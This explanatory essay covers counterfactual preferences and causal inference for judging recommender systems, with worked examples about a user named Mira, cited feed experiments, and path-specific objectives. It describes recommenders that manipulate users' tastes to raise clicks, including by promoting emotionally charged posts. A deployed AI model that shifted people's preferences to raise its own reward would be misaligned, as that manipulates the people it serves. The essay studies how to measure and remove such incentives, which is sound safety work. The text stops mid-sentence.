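# Measuring an AI system's impact by the preferences people would have had without it

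## The missing preferences: an example and the concepts needed

Many AI systems interact with the same people repeatedly, and some of them change what those people want. Recommender systems, which choose the stories, videos or products that a user sees, are the usual example. It is hard to judge whether such a system has served someone well by checking whether they got what they wanted, because the system helped to form those wants. One response is to ask what the person would have wanted without the system, which is called their counterfactual preferences. Several proposals for safe AI depend on these preferences, although they belong to a course of events that never happened.

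Mira installs a news app in January, when she mostly likes local reporting. The app's makers trained its recommender to get clicks, and political commentary gets more of them, so commentary takes up more of her feed each month. By June, stories about council meetings bore her, and she opens the commentary first and enjoys it. If the app had listed stories in order of publication, she would still prefer the local reporting. Did the app serve her well, given that it changed what she likes?

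Some invented numbers show the difficulty. With her current tastes, a piece of commentary is worth 0.9 to her and a local report 0.2. With the tastes she would have had without the recommender, commentary is worth 0.3 and a local report 0.8. The recommender gives her eight pieces of commentary and two local reports a day, where the chronological list would have given her three and seven.

| | Valued by the tastes she has now | Valued by the tastes she would have had |
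|---|---|---|
| Recommender's feed | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Chronological feed | 4.1 | 6.5 |

The recommender's feed is much better by her present tastes but much worse by the tastes she would have had without the recommender. If each feed is scored by the tastes that go with it, the recommender's feed also comes out ahead, 7.6 to 6.5, but that comparison changes both the feed and the tastes used to judge it. Of the two scores, only the 7.6 comes from the life she has actually led.

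System designers want such comparisons because engagement figures do not measure changes in taste. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, so long as the user stayed engaged. Designers also cannot easily specify which preferences users ought to have, a task that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call "unenviable" in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. With a comparison to some other system, they do not have to.

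The deployed policy is the recommender's rule for choosing stories, and the default policy is the alternative, here the chronological list. Path-specific objectives and impact measures both rely on comparing the two. Path-specific objectives count an action's effect on reward only along chosen causal paths, while impact measures score how much a system changed the world. Both need a causal model of how the system's decisions affect the user's preferences, as Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*.

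### A model in which tastes are a variable

A structural causal model gives "what Mira would have wanted" a definite meaning. It starts from the variables that the modeller wants to explain, called endogenous. Here they are F, the feed she gets from January to June; T, her tastes in June; and Y, how well June's stories suit her. Everything the model leaves out goes into background variables, called exogenous and written ε: her upbringing, her friends, what happened in town that spring. Each endogenous variable then gets a function that fixes its value from its causes:

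$T = f_T(F, \varepsilon_T)$

$Y = f_Y(F, T, \varepsilon_Y)$

F also has a function, the policy that picks her stories. Finally, the model needs a probability distribution over ε, which represents all of the model's uncertainty. The value of ε determines everything else, so a single value can represent a particular person in a particular situation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same example, in which political or apolitical posts affect a user's opinion, and the posts and opinion together determine the clicks.

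Putting T inside the model departs from much work on AI alignment, which treats preferences as a fixed target that exists before the system arrives and that the system should find out and serve. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject this view and model preferences as state variables, quantities that change as the person interacts with the system. They distinguish several layers of preferences, from momentary wants through goals and identity to long-held values. One of their examples is a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan in a weekend. Using a single T for Mira ignores the distinctions between those layers, but it keeps the feature that matters here, which is that T is both an effect of the feed and the source of the feed's value.

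### Interventions and potential outcomes

Looking at what users like when their feeds contain little commentary is a misleading way to learn how the feed affects tastes, because many of them get little commentary as a result of never clicking on it. The do-operator instead represents setting the feed directly. If F is 1 for the recommender's feed and 0 for the chronological one, do(F = 0) replaces the function that normally determines F with the constant 0 and leaves every other function and the distribution of ε unchanged. The feed then no longer depends on what the user clicked before, but tastes still depend on the feed.

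Strictly, a policy is a rule rather than a constant, since even a chronological list varies with the day's news. The analyst can still intervene by replacing the policy with a new function instead of a constant, which Everitt and colleagues call a soft intervention.

A potential outcome is the value that a variable would take, for a given person, under such an intervention. $T_0$ is the tastes Mira would have after six months of the chronological feed, and $T_1$ is her tastes after six months of the recommender. (The subscripts come from Donald Rubin's 1974 work, as Pearl (2001) records in *Direct and Indirect Effects*.) Both use the same ε, so the comparison concerns one person with one background. Since Mira had the recommender, $T_1$ describes her actual tastes and $T_0$ her counterfactual preferences. Nobody can observe both. Switching her to the chronological feed now would not reveal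 $T_0$, because it would show how she responds to that feed starting in June, after six months of the recommender, and $T_0$ depends on how she would have responded starting in January.

### Stories from one world, tastes from the other

Potential outcomes of this simple kind cover two cells of the table. $Y_1$ is the 7.6, the recommender's feed valued by the tastes that came with it, and $Y_0$ is the 6.5. The 4.0 is a stranger quantity, because it takes the stories from one world and the tastes from the other. In symbols it is $Y_{1,T_0}$, a nested counterfactual, so called because one potential outcome sits inside another. To compute it from a complete model, an analyst would:

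1. fix ε at the value that describes Mira;
2. set the feed to 0 and work out her tastes, $T_0$;
3. return to the same ε, set the feed to 1, and put $T_0$ in the place of the tastes that this feed would have produced;
4. read off Y.

No single history contains this combination, because Mira cannot spend six months with the recommender and still have, in June, the tastes she would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless build their measure of unwanted preference change around a quantity of this form. The quantity is the value of the content a user chose under one recommender, judged by the preferences the user would have developed under another.

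The construction comes from the general theory of causation. Pearl introduced it to separate a cause's direct effect from its indirect effects. One of his examples was discrimination in hiring. A US court had held that the question in such a case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same." For a male job applicant, the analyst therefore changes the sex the employer believes him to be but keeps the qualifications he has as a man. Mira's case has the same structure, with the feed in place of sex and tastes in place of qualifications.

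Pearl also described the simpler alternative of holding the intermediate variable at one level for everybody. An evaluator could value every user's feed by a single set of tastes chosen in advance. The evaluator would not need to know what Mira would have wanted, but for the same reason could not tell how well her feed serves those preferences. The same feed would get the same score for a user who would have come to love commentary under any policy as for one who came to love it because of the recommender.

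### What it takes for data to settle the answer

All of this assumes a complete model, but nobody has one for Mira. The app's owners have only data. A quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data, together with stated assumptions, determines its value. One way to check is to look for two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on all the data but give different values for the quantity. If two such models exist, the quantity is not identifiable, and more data of the same kind will not help.

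Suppose the owners have only their logs, which show that readers with a lot of commentary in their feeds also like commentary. Perhaps the feed made them like it, in which case $T_0$ differs from $T_1$. Or perhaps an election was coming, these readers were drifting towards commentary anyway, and the recommender followed them, in which case $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the same. Both explanations can fit the same logs, and data from another million readers would make the estimate of the correlation more precise without helping to show which explanation is right.

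Even when a quantity can't be identified, we may still be able to narrow its range. When the models that fit the data give different answers, Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, look for the lowest and highest of those answers. The true answer lies between these bounds, which are equal when the quantity is identifiable.

The kind of data available makes a large difference. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) uses a ladder with three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. Logs of what users read and clicked belong to seeing. The average tastes of a population under do(F = 0) belong to doing, the rung for experiments. Mira's own tastes under the chronological feed, given that she in fact had the recommender, belong to imagining, and so does the 4.0. Even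 complete information about the lower two rungs can leave questions on the top rung unanswered.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question "What does Mira really want?" can mean at least three things, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The causal question is what she would have wanted under the default policy, which is the value of $T_0$. Engineers already ask questions of this form about behaviour. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Lee and Tong, 2026) describes a framework used at Netflix to estimate what a recommender would have done, and what engagement would have followed, without a particular title or decision about the model. Engagement is at least recorded in the world that did happen, but even there tastes can only be inferred from what people do and say.

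That gap raises the inference question of how anyone can infer a preference from behaviour, which would arise even if the recommender had changed nothing. Suppose Mira opens the commentary first. She may enjoy it and choose well, she may dislike it but habitually click on whatever annoys her, or she may click on whatever is at the top. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a set of wants paired with a "planner" that turns those wants into actions. Very different pairs can produce the same behaviour, even when their wants are opposite. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how rational the person is, which can't be derived from observation alone.

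Clicks are also doubtful evidence because they mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions and give less weight to reflective ones, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) notes. Asking Mira directly has a drawback too, since the wording and order of questions can alter the preferences people express, as Kanwal and Tran point out in their review of the psychology. In practice, researchers infer preferences from choices by assuming a choice model, a formula that links the two. In the one that Carroll and colleagues use for recommenders, the probability that a user picks an item rises exponentially with the item's value to that user. The inferred preferences may be wrong if the formula doesn't match how people actually choose.

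Solving one problem would not solve the other. If we could read Mira's mind perfectly in June, we would know $T_1$ but learn nothing about $T_0$. If we could perfectly predict what she would have clicked on under the chronological feed, we would still have to infer her tastes in that world from those clicks.

The normative question is which preferences ought to count, and it can remain open even when all the facts are known. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Both preferences are clear, but it is unclear which one the assistant should follow. The paper also observes that retelling an example can reverse people's intuitions about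 it while its mathematical structure stays the same. For example, if Mira started out fond of celebrity gossip and the recommender led her to become absorbed in long reports about the courts, every number in her table could stay the same, but many people would now side with the tastes she acquired.

So neither counterfactual nor actual preferences have automatic authority. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes of preference, such as those that come from thinking over all the information, from illegitimate ones that an AI system should perhaps ignore. Telling them apart again requires knowing what caused the change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) holds that satisfying a preference that a system induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that goes with an informed commitment, which the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. On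 that view, it matters a good deal whether Mira understood what the feed was doing and could have left.

Someone who is sure that counterfactual preferences should count must still say which counterfactual they mean. Carroll and colleagues write that to say a system influenced a person, one has to answer the question "relative to what?" The comparison could be a chronological list, a feed of random stories, a feed chosen by a human editor, or no app at all, and each could have left Mira with different tastes in June. No fact about Mira determines which comparison is right, so $T_0$ has no definite value until somebody chooses one.

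## A randomised experiment that still leaves the answer open

Suppose the makers of Mira's app settle on the chronological list as the default policy. They can then assign new users at random to the recommender or the list, as in a medical trial. The two groups start out alike on average, which removes the rival explanation that made the logs useless. An approaching election would push both groups towards politics, so it could not explain a difference between them.

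Six months later the company measures what everyone prefers. Suppose for simplicity that people prefer either politics or local news, that the company measures this without error, and that the groups are so large that we can ignore chance differences between them. The company finds that 60% of users with the recommender prefer politics, compared with 50% of users with the list.

The experiment therefore identifies the average shift, with the recommender raising the share of users who prefer politics by 10 percentage points. The company may also want to know what share of users now have a different preference from the one they would have had with the list, but the experiment does not show that this share is also 10%.

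### How many users did the recommender change?

Call the share of users who would prefer politics under either feed *a*. Let *b* be the share who would prefer it only with the recommender, *c* the share who would prefer it only with the list, and *d* the share who would prefer local news either way. The experiment supplies two equations, and the shares must add up to one:

$a + b = 0.6, \qquad a + c = 0.5, \qquad a + b + c + d = 1$

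That gives three equations for four unknowns. The share of users whose preference depends on the feed is $b + c$, which equals $1.1 - 2a$. The value of *a* is at most 0.5, because only half the users prefer politics with the list, and at least 0.1, because groups containing 60% and 50% of the same population must overlap by at least 10% of it. The share whose preference depends on the feed can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

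For any two shares *p* and *q*, the same steps give

$|p - q| \;\le\; \text{share changed} \;\le\; \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$

Here are three populations that would all produce the company's results.

| | Fewest changes | Tastes unrelated across feeds | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics under either feed | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Politics only with the recommender | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Politics only with the list | 0% | 20% | 40% |
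| Local news under either feed | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| **Preference depends on the feed** | **10%** | **50%** | **90%** |

In the population on the left, the recommender drew one user in ten towards politics and left everyone else's preference unchanged. In the population on the right, it reversed nearly everyone's preference, and most of the reversals cancelled out in the average. The company could not find out which population it has by running a larger experiment.

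Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove the general point with a pair of tiny models. In both, a hidden variable sorts people into three equally large groups, and a cause with two settings acts on an outcome that is either present or absent. In one model the outcome flips for all three groups when the cause changes. In the other it flips for only one group. Yet every possible experiment gives the same results in both models, with the outcome present in two thirds of people under one setting and one third under the other. (The formula above gives a range of one third to one for those shares, so the two models sit at its two ends.)

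If we also assume that the recommender never turns anyone away from politics, then *c* is zero and exactly 10% of users changed. The experiment could have refuted this assumption if politics had turned out less popular with the recommender than with the list, but it can't confirm the assumption.

### Does the item shown suit the missing preference?

A path-specific objective, which gives a recommender no credit for changing tastes, depends on a related quantity. Suppose that on one day in June the recommender shows each user one item, and the item is about politics for 60% of users. With the list, 50% of users would have preferred politics. How often does the item shown match the preference its viewer would have had with the list?

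The company knows both percentages, but they come from different groups of people. It observes what the recommender shows one group and what the other group prefers when using the list, but never both for the same person. Let *m* be the share of users who see politics and would have preferred it with the list. The share who see local news and would have preferred that is then $1 - 0.6 - 0.5 + m$, or $m - 0.1$, so the chance of a match is $2m - 0.1$. Since *m* can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the chance of a match can be anywhere between 10% and 90%.

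If the recommender shows all users exactly what they now prefer, a match is a user whose preference did not change, so the range is the same as before.

Analysts who want a single number usually assume cross-world independence. Here the assumption is that what the recommender would show a user is statistically independent of what that user would have preferred with the list. The chance of a match is then

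$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.5$

So the assumption reduces an 80-point range to a single figure of 50%, which the data support no more than any other figure in the range.

### Why no experiment can test the assumption

Checking cross-world independence directly would require observing both of Mira's possible histories, and the company can observe only one. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) allows for rare exceptions, where a valid crossover trial can give the same person both treatments in turn. The first treatment must have no lasting effect that matters for the second, and a feed that changes tastes does have such an effect.

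The assumption can also fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose half the users are curious and the company has no record of it. With the list, 90% of the curious users and 10% of the others would come to prefer politics. The recommender shows politics to 90% of the curious users and 30% of the others. Averaged over all users, the figures are 60% for the recommender and 50% for the list, as in the experiment. The chance of a match is 82% among the curious and 66% among the others, or 74% overall. Now suppose the recommender instead showed politics to 30% of the curious users and 90% of the others, perhaps to introduce people to something new. The experiment would again give 60% and 50%, but the overall chance of a match would be 26%.

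Even a more elaborate experiment may fail to expose a trait of this kind, as Robins and colleagues show with an invented pair of studies on river blindness. The drug ivermectin treats the disease, but in some patients the dying larvae provoke an immune reaction that damages the eye. In the first study, researchers assign the drug at random and provide a clinic that can treat the reaction. In the second, people outside the trial decide whether to buy the drug from local shops, and they have no clinic. The question is how well people would see if they took the drug just as they do outside the trial but also had the clinic.

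Some people are more willing than others to accept medical care. Outside the trial, this willingness influences who takes the drug but does not otherwise affect eyesight, since there is no clinic to visit. Inside the trial, chance decides who takes the drug, but willingness influences who accepts treatment at the clinic. No hidden trait therefore affects both drug use and eyesight within either setting, but willingness links them across the two settings, because the people who would choose the drug outside the trial are also the people who would use the clinic inside it. Researchers could randomise both the setting and the drug, in all four combinations, and still find no sign of this link.

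Without assuming cross-world independence, an analyst can justify only a range. Robins and colleagues give the tightest possible bounds for variables with two values, and their formula gives the same bounds of 10% and 90% for the company's numbers.

### The recanting witness

So far, a fixed rule could have chosen the item shown. A personalised recommender makes the problem harder, because its choice in June depends on what the user has come to like since January. The user's tastes then influence which item the recommender picks and also determine how well that item suits the user. To judge whether the deployed system's pick suits the counterfactual preference, we need to know which item the recommender picks given the tastes formed under it, and how well that item suits the tastes the user would have formed under the list.

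```
                       tastes formed with the recommender
                     ┌─────────────> item shown ──────────┐
 policy ──> tastes ──┤                                    ├──> fit
                     └────────────────────────────────────┘
                       tastes formed with the list
```

Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness, after a witness who changes the story. Their definition starts from a causal graph with a cause *Z*, an outcome *Y*, and a chosen set of arrows along which the analyst wants to count the effect of *Z*. A variable *R*, different from *Z*, is a recanting witness if it meets three conditions:

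1. a path leads from *Z* to *R* along chosen arrows;
2. a path leads from *R* to *Y* along chosen arrows;
3. another path leads from *R* to *Y* that uses at least one arrow outside the chosen set.

By the theorem, if the graph contains a recanting witness, the path-specific effect is not identifiable, even with the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. If it contains none, those experiments do identify the effect, provided that the model is Markovian. In a Markovian model, each background variable feeds into only one function, so no hidden trait can influence two of the variables.

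Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Someone might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because the question requires it to have two values at once. Pneumonia must take its value with AZT when it affects survival directly, and its value without AZT when it affects survival through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers does have an answer, since headaches in this graph affect survival only through the painkillers.

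The second half of the theorem needs its proviso because a Markovian model guarantees cross-world independence only between different variables. When the recommender follows a fixed rule, ruling out hidden curiosity among Mira's fellow users is enough to justify the figure of 50%. It is not enough when there is a recanting witness, because the calculation then needs the joint distribution of the tastes a person forms with the recommender and the tastes the same person would form with the list. These are two versions of the same variable, both come from the same background $\varepsilon_T$, and a Markovian model gives no reason to think them independent.

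Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception. In a linear model, a given change in a cause changes its effect by the same amount for everybody, so the average effect along a path can be calculated from the coefficients without the joint distribution. That is a strong assumption to make about taste, since it means that the feed shifts every user's taste by the same amount.

### Replacing the question with one that a trial can answer

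Robins and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop asking for cross-world quantities and look for interventions they could in principle carry out. In their example, a researcher wants to know how much of the effect of cigarettes on heart attacks does not pass through high blood pressure. In the usual notation this is a nested counterfactual, with smoking set to "yes" and blood pressure set to the value it would have had without smoking. Suppose, though, that nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in a cigarette do not affect blood pressure. A nicotine-free cigarette would then produce this combination, which had seemed impossible in any single world. Once such cigarettes exist, researchers can run a trial to compare the predicted effect with what happens to people who smoke them.

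The method is to split the treatment into components and intervene on each separately. For a feed, the natural split is over time. The company could give some users the list from January to May and switch on the recommender in June. These users would arrive in June with the tastes the list produced. Because all of this would happen to real people in one world, the company could observe how well the recommender's picks suit them.

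But this approach has a limitation in the very case at issue. The recommender in June would respond to clicks from people with list-formed tastes, so it wouldn't make the picks it makes for Mira, who has used it since January. Robins and colleagues prove that their approach and the nested one stay closely linked in models with independent background variables, except when there is a recanting witness. A company that runs the split experiment on a personalised recommender therefore gets a sound answer about a different quantity. That answer may be more useful to somebody deciding whether to switch the recommender on, but Mira can't learn from it whether her present feed suits the person she would have been.

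### Which comparisons an experiment can settle

Not every comparison between worlds is out of reach, since the average shift of 10 points is one and the company can compute it. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, find where the line falls. They consider loss functions, which score a decision by how bad it is, and let the score depend on what would have happened under every option as well as on what did happen. They assume data as good as a randomised trial provides, perhaps after adjustment for recorded characteristics. The difference in average loss between any two ways of deciding is then identifiable if and only if the loss is additive:

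$\ell(d;\, y_0, y_1, \dots) = \omega_0(d, y_0) + \omega_1(d, y_1) + \dots + \varpi(y_0, y_1, \dots)$

Each $\omega$ term may depend on the decision *d* and on one potential outcome. The last term may depend on all the potential outcomes together but must not depend on the decision, so it cancels when the analyst compares two policies. If that term is zero, the average loss is identifiable, as well as the difference between policies.

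In one of their medical examples, a doctor might want to penalise using an invasive treatment on a patient who would have survived with a milder one. This loss is additive because the penalty depends on one potential outcome at a time. A doctor who believes that harming a patient is worse than failing to save one needs a loss that specifically penalises treating patients who would live without treatment and die with it. This loss depends on two potential outcomes together, so it is not additive. The distinction matters for the measures of counterfactual harm discussed later.

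Suppose the company wants to penalise the recommender one point for every user whose preference differs from what it would have been with the list. If politics is coded as 1 and local news as 0, the penalty for a user is $T_0 + T_1 - 2T_0T_1$. Because of the product $T_0T_1$, this penalty cannot be written as a sum of separate terms for the two worlds. The average shift uses only $T_1 - T_0$, which has no product. A designer who wants a penalty that an experiment can estimate has to avoid such products, and so cannot count the individuals who changed.

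The company can still estimate the chance of a match in some cases. Koch and Imai assume that the analyst knows what the policy being evaluated would have decided for every person, even those who got something else. If the recommender picks June's item from a user's January history alone, the company can satisfy this assumption. It runs the recommender in the background for users of the list, records the picks without displaying them, and compares each pick with the user's actual taste. The chance of a match is then an ordinary average. But if the pick depends on six months of clicks made in response to the recommender, the company lacks the data to compute it, because users of the list never made those clicks.

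Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*. They study rules that compare a person's outcome under treatment with the same person's outcome without it. They show that even a randomised trial generally cannot identify the average result of such a rule unless the rule can be written as a difference between two scores. They instead compare a treated person with an untreated person who has the same recorded characteristics.

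How well this substitute works depends on the records. With no records, matching means pairing users at random, and half of the company's pairs would differ in preference. Suppose instead the records show that half the users read politics before they installed the app. Among them, 95% prefer politics with the recommender and 90% with the list. Among the others, 25% do with the recommender and 10% with the list. The overall shares are still 60% and 50%, but matching within each half lowers the share of differing pairs to 22% and narrows the bounds on the share of users who changed from 10–90% to 10–25%.

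Good background data therefore help a great deal, but they do not make the matched figure equal the true one unless they include every characteristic that affects how the two outcomes compare. Parnas and colleagues note that in medicine some of these characteristics may be genetic or unknown. It would also be enough to assume that a person's two outcomes are independent given the records, but Parnas and colleagues consider this unlikely. For tastes, it would mean that what Mira likes with one feed gives no clue to what she would like with the other, beyond what her records show.

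### What experiments on real feeds have measured

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment on X, formerly Twitter, run without the platform's help. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Each change had its own control group with an unaltered ranking. The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three were a baseline.

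Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

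These figures are averages, so a gain of 2.11 degrees could mean that every participant warmed by about two degrees, or that a tenth of them warmed by about 21 degrees and the rest did not change. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between groups, including between the two parties. This result makes it less likely that the effect is limited to one party, but we learn little from it about how the effect varies among individuals within a group.

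Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) come closer to Mira's case in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, because they compared the platform's algorithmic feed with its chronological one. In the summer of 2023 they paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment shows what happens when people switch the algorithm on and when they switch it off.

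Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Partisanship and hostility between the parties did not change measurably.

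On the Trump question, 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on held the view, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. If we take these sample shares at face value, the formula from the start of this section implies that the answer depended on the assigned feed for between about 6% and 45% of these users.

### Does switching the feed off bring the old tastes back?

If turning off an algorithm reversed its effect on users' preferences, a company could recover counterfactual preferences by giving users the default feed for a while. But on X, users who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no significant change in any of the political attitudes that Gauthier and colleagues measured. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political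 attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues propose a mechanism based on the accounts people follow. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so its content depends on what the algorithm led the user to follow earlier. The researchers examined what the chronological feed would contain at the end of the study for users who had begun on it. The share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had not. So on a platform like X, the recommender would have altered even the chronological feed that Mira got in June.

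This is good evidence that a return to the default does not simply undo the past, but it does not show that the algorithm caused the long-time users' attitudes and that those attitudes then persisted. The researchers had no measurements from before those users first encountered the algorithm. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from people who accept the standard one, and those differences may have made some of them react more strongly to the algorithm. The asymmetry remained after adjustment for recorded characteristics such as age and education, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute.

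A recommender can also prolong the effects of what users saw in the past. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign on a Chinese short-video platform in 2022. Celebrities recorded short clips urging viewers to go to bed, and between 1 and 5 a.m. the platform raised the clips' ranking for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user after one clip appeared. Late-night use in the treated group nevertheless rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign.

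Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the clips revealed an appetite for celebrity videos which the recommender had been underserving. The recommender learned from the viewers' response and kept serving related videos after the boost ended. On this account the viewers' tastes need not have changed, so a lasting change in behaviour is weak evidence of a lasting change in taste. Anyone who wants to restore an earlier state would also have to reset the recommender as well as its users.

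### When the control group shares a platform with everyone else

All the calculations so far assume that users with the list have the tastes they would have in a world without the recommender. This depends on what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires, in part, that one person's outcome does not depend on which treatment other people receive. That requirement is often not met on a shared platform.

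*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a large recommendation system began to show one group of users more recently published content. That group consumed more of it, as expected, but so did the control group, whose algorithm had not been changed. Both algorithms learned from a shared pool of data, so the treated users' behaviour led the control algorithm to recommend newer content too. Sharing between friends is unlikely to explain the result, because the experimenters assigned whole countries to one arm or the other.

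Such leakage usually makes two systems look more alike than they are, but Li and colleagues prove that it can also make the worse one look better. They consider an algorithm that always picks whichever option has done best so far. On its own, it may settle on a poor option and never discover a better one. If it shares data with a rival that experiments, it benefits from the rival's discoveries without any failed trials of its own, so it can win the test even though it would do much worse if the company gave it to everybody. They suggest checking whether overall performance falls when the apparent winner gets a larger share of users. If it does, the test probably picked the wrong system.

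A chronological list doesn't learn from data, so Mira's company avoids this particular problem, but writers' responses to the recommender can still distort its experiment. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that the system serving most of the traffic also shapes which content becomes popular and what creators have reason to make. If the recommender rewards commentary, local journalists will write more of it, and it will turn up in the chronological list as well.

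"Without the recommender" can therefore mean either that Mira alone has the list while everybody else keeps the recommender, or that nobody has the recommender. A small control group on a platform that the recommender dominates measures preferences in the first case. Suppose that 50% of users prefer politics in that case, but only 40% would if the recommender had never existed. The recommender's average effect is then 20 percentage points rather than 10, and the share of users whose preference it changed is anywhere between 20% and 100%. Assigning whole towns or countries to one feed would better approximate a world without the recommender, because local writers would then serve readers who mostly have the same feed. However, the company would have far fewer units to compare.

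## Path-specific objectives: judging a recommender by tastes it did not shape

The company could train its recommender so that it gets no reward from changing people, instead of measuring how far it changes them. Farquhar and colleagues propose a general method for this. The designers name the parts of the world that the system should not use as a means to an end, and they train it on a reward that leaves out whatever it gains by influencing those parts. They still have to estimate what Mira would have liked if the recommender had not influenced her tastes, because the reward depends on how well the stories suit somebody's tastes.

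### Delicate and robust states

The method divides the state of the world into delicate and robust parts. Delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs, is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Everything else is robust. For Mira's app, her tastes are delicate, while the robust state might include which stories she has read and whether she opens the app tomorrow.

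A reward can be hard to specify for several reasons. There may be no ethically defensible ranking of the possibilities, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. If the delicate state is the code that calculates the reward, a penalty for altering it may fail because the altered code may no longer impose it. The law can also be an obstacle, since a trading system rewarded for moving an asset's price may be manipulating the market. Designers may also want a division of labour, much as we may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

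Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function does not work. A recommender rewarded only for clicks can still get more reward by changing users' tastes, because tastes affect clicks.

### Testing for an incentive to change tastes

An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises its reward. Everitt and colleagues define it with a nested counterfactual. Let *U* be the agent's total reward, *X* the variable in question, and $X_d$ the value that *X* would take if the agent made some other decision *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

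$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}\,]$

where pa stands for what the agent observes when it decides. To apply this to Mira, keep the recommender's best feed but give her the tastes that a different feed would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, her tastes are a tool for getting clicks.

We can tell from a causal graph whether such an incentive is possible, without calculating these quantities. Everitt and colleagues prove that some model with a given graph contains the incentive if and only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through *X* to the reward. The graph does not show how strong the incentive is or whether a particular system has it. For a recommender that earns reward from clicks, the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks. The recommender could exploit this path by showing posts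 that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

The definition excludes variables that the agent cannot affect. The recommender would benefit from choosing the tastes Mira had before she installed the app, but none of its decisions can change them. The definition also excludes side effects. If the feed ruins her sleep but her sleep has no effect on her clicks, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on her sleep.

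### Cutting the paths

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by cutting the arrows into the delicate state from both actions and the robust state. If they cut only the arrows from actions, the recommender could still influence Mira's tastes through the stories she has read.

```
 action ────────> robust state ────────> reward
    │                  │                   ^
    ✕                  ✕                   │
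    └───────────> delicate state ──────────┘
```

The cuts exist only in the model that supplies the training reward. The feed still affects tastes in the real world, but the recommender gets no reward for what it gains by changing them. The model uses the tastes that would have followed a default action instead of those that the action being evaluated would produce.

Write *a* for the action under evaluation, $\bar a$ for the default action, *Z* for the delicate state over all later steps, and π for the policy that the system will follow after this decision. The designer scores *a* as follows:

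1. fix the background variables ε, and work out how the delicate state would develop after $\bar a$, which gives $Z_{\bar a}$;
2. return to the same ε and let the system take *a*, followed by π;
3. at every later step, put the delicate state from $Z_{\bar a}$ in the place of the one that *a* would have produced;
4. add up the rewards.

In symbols, the score is

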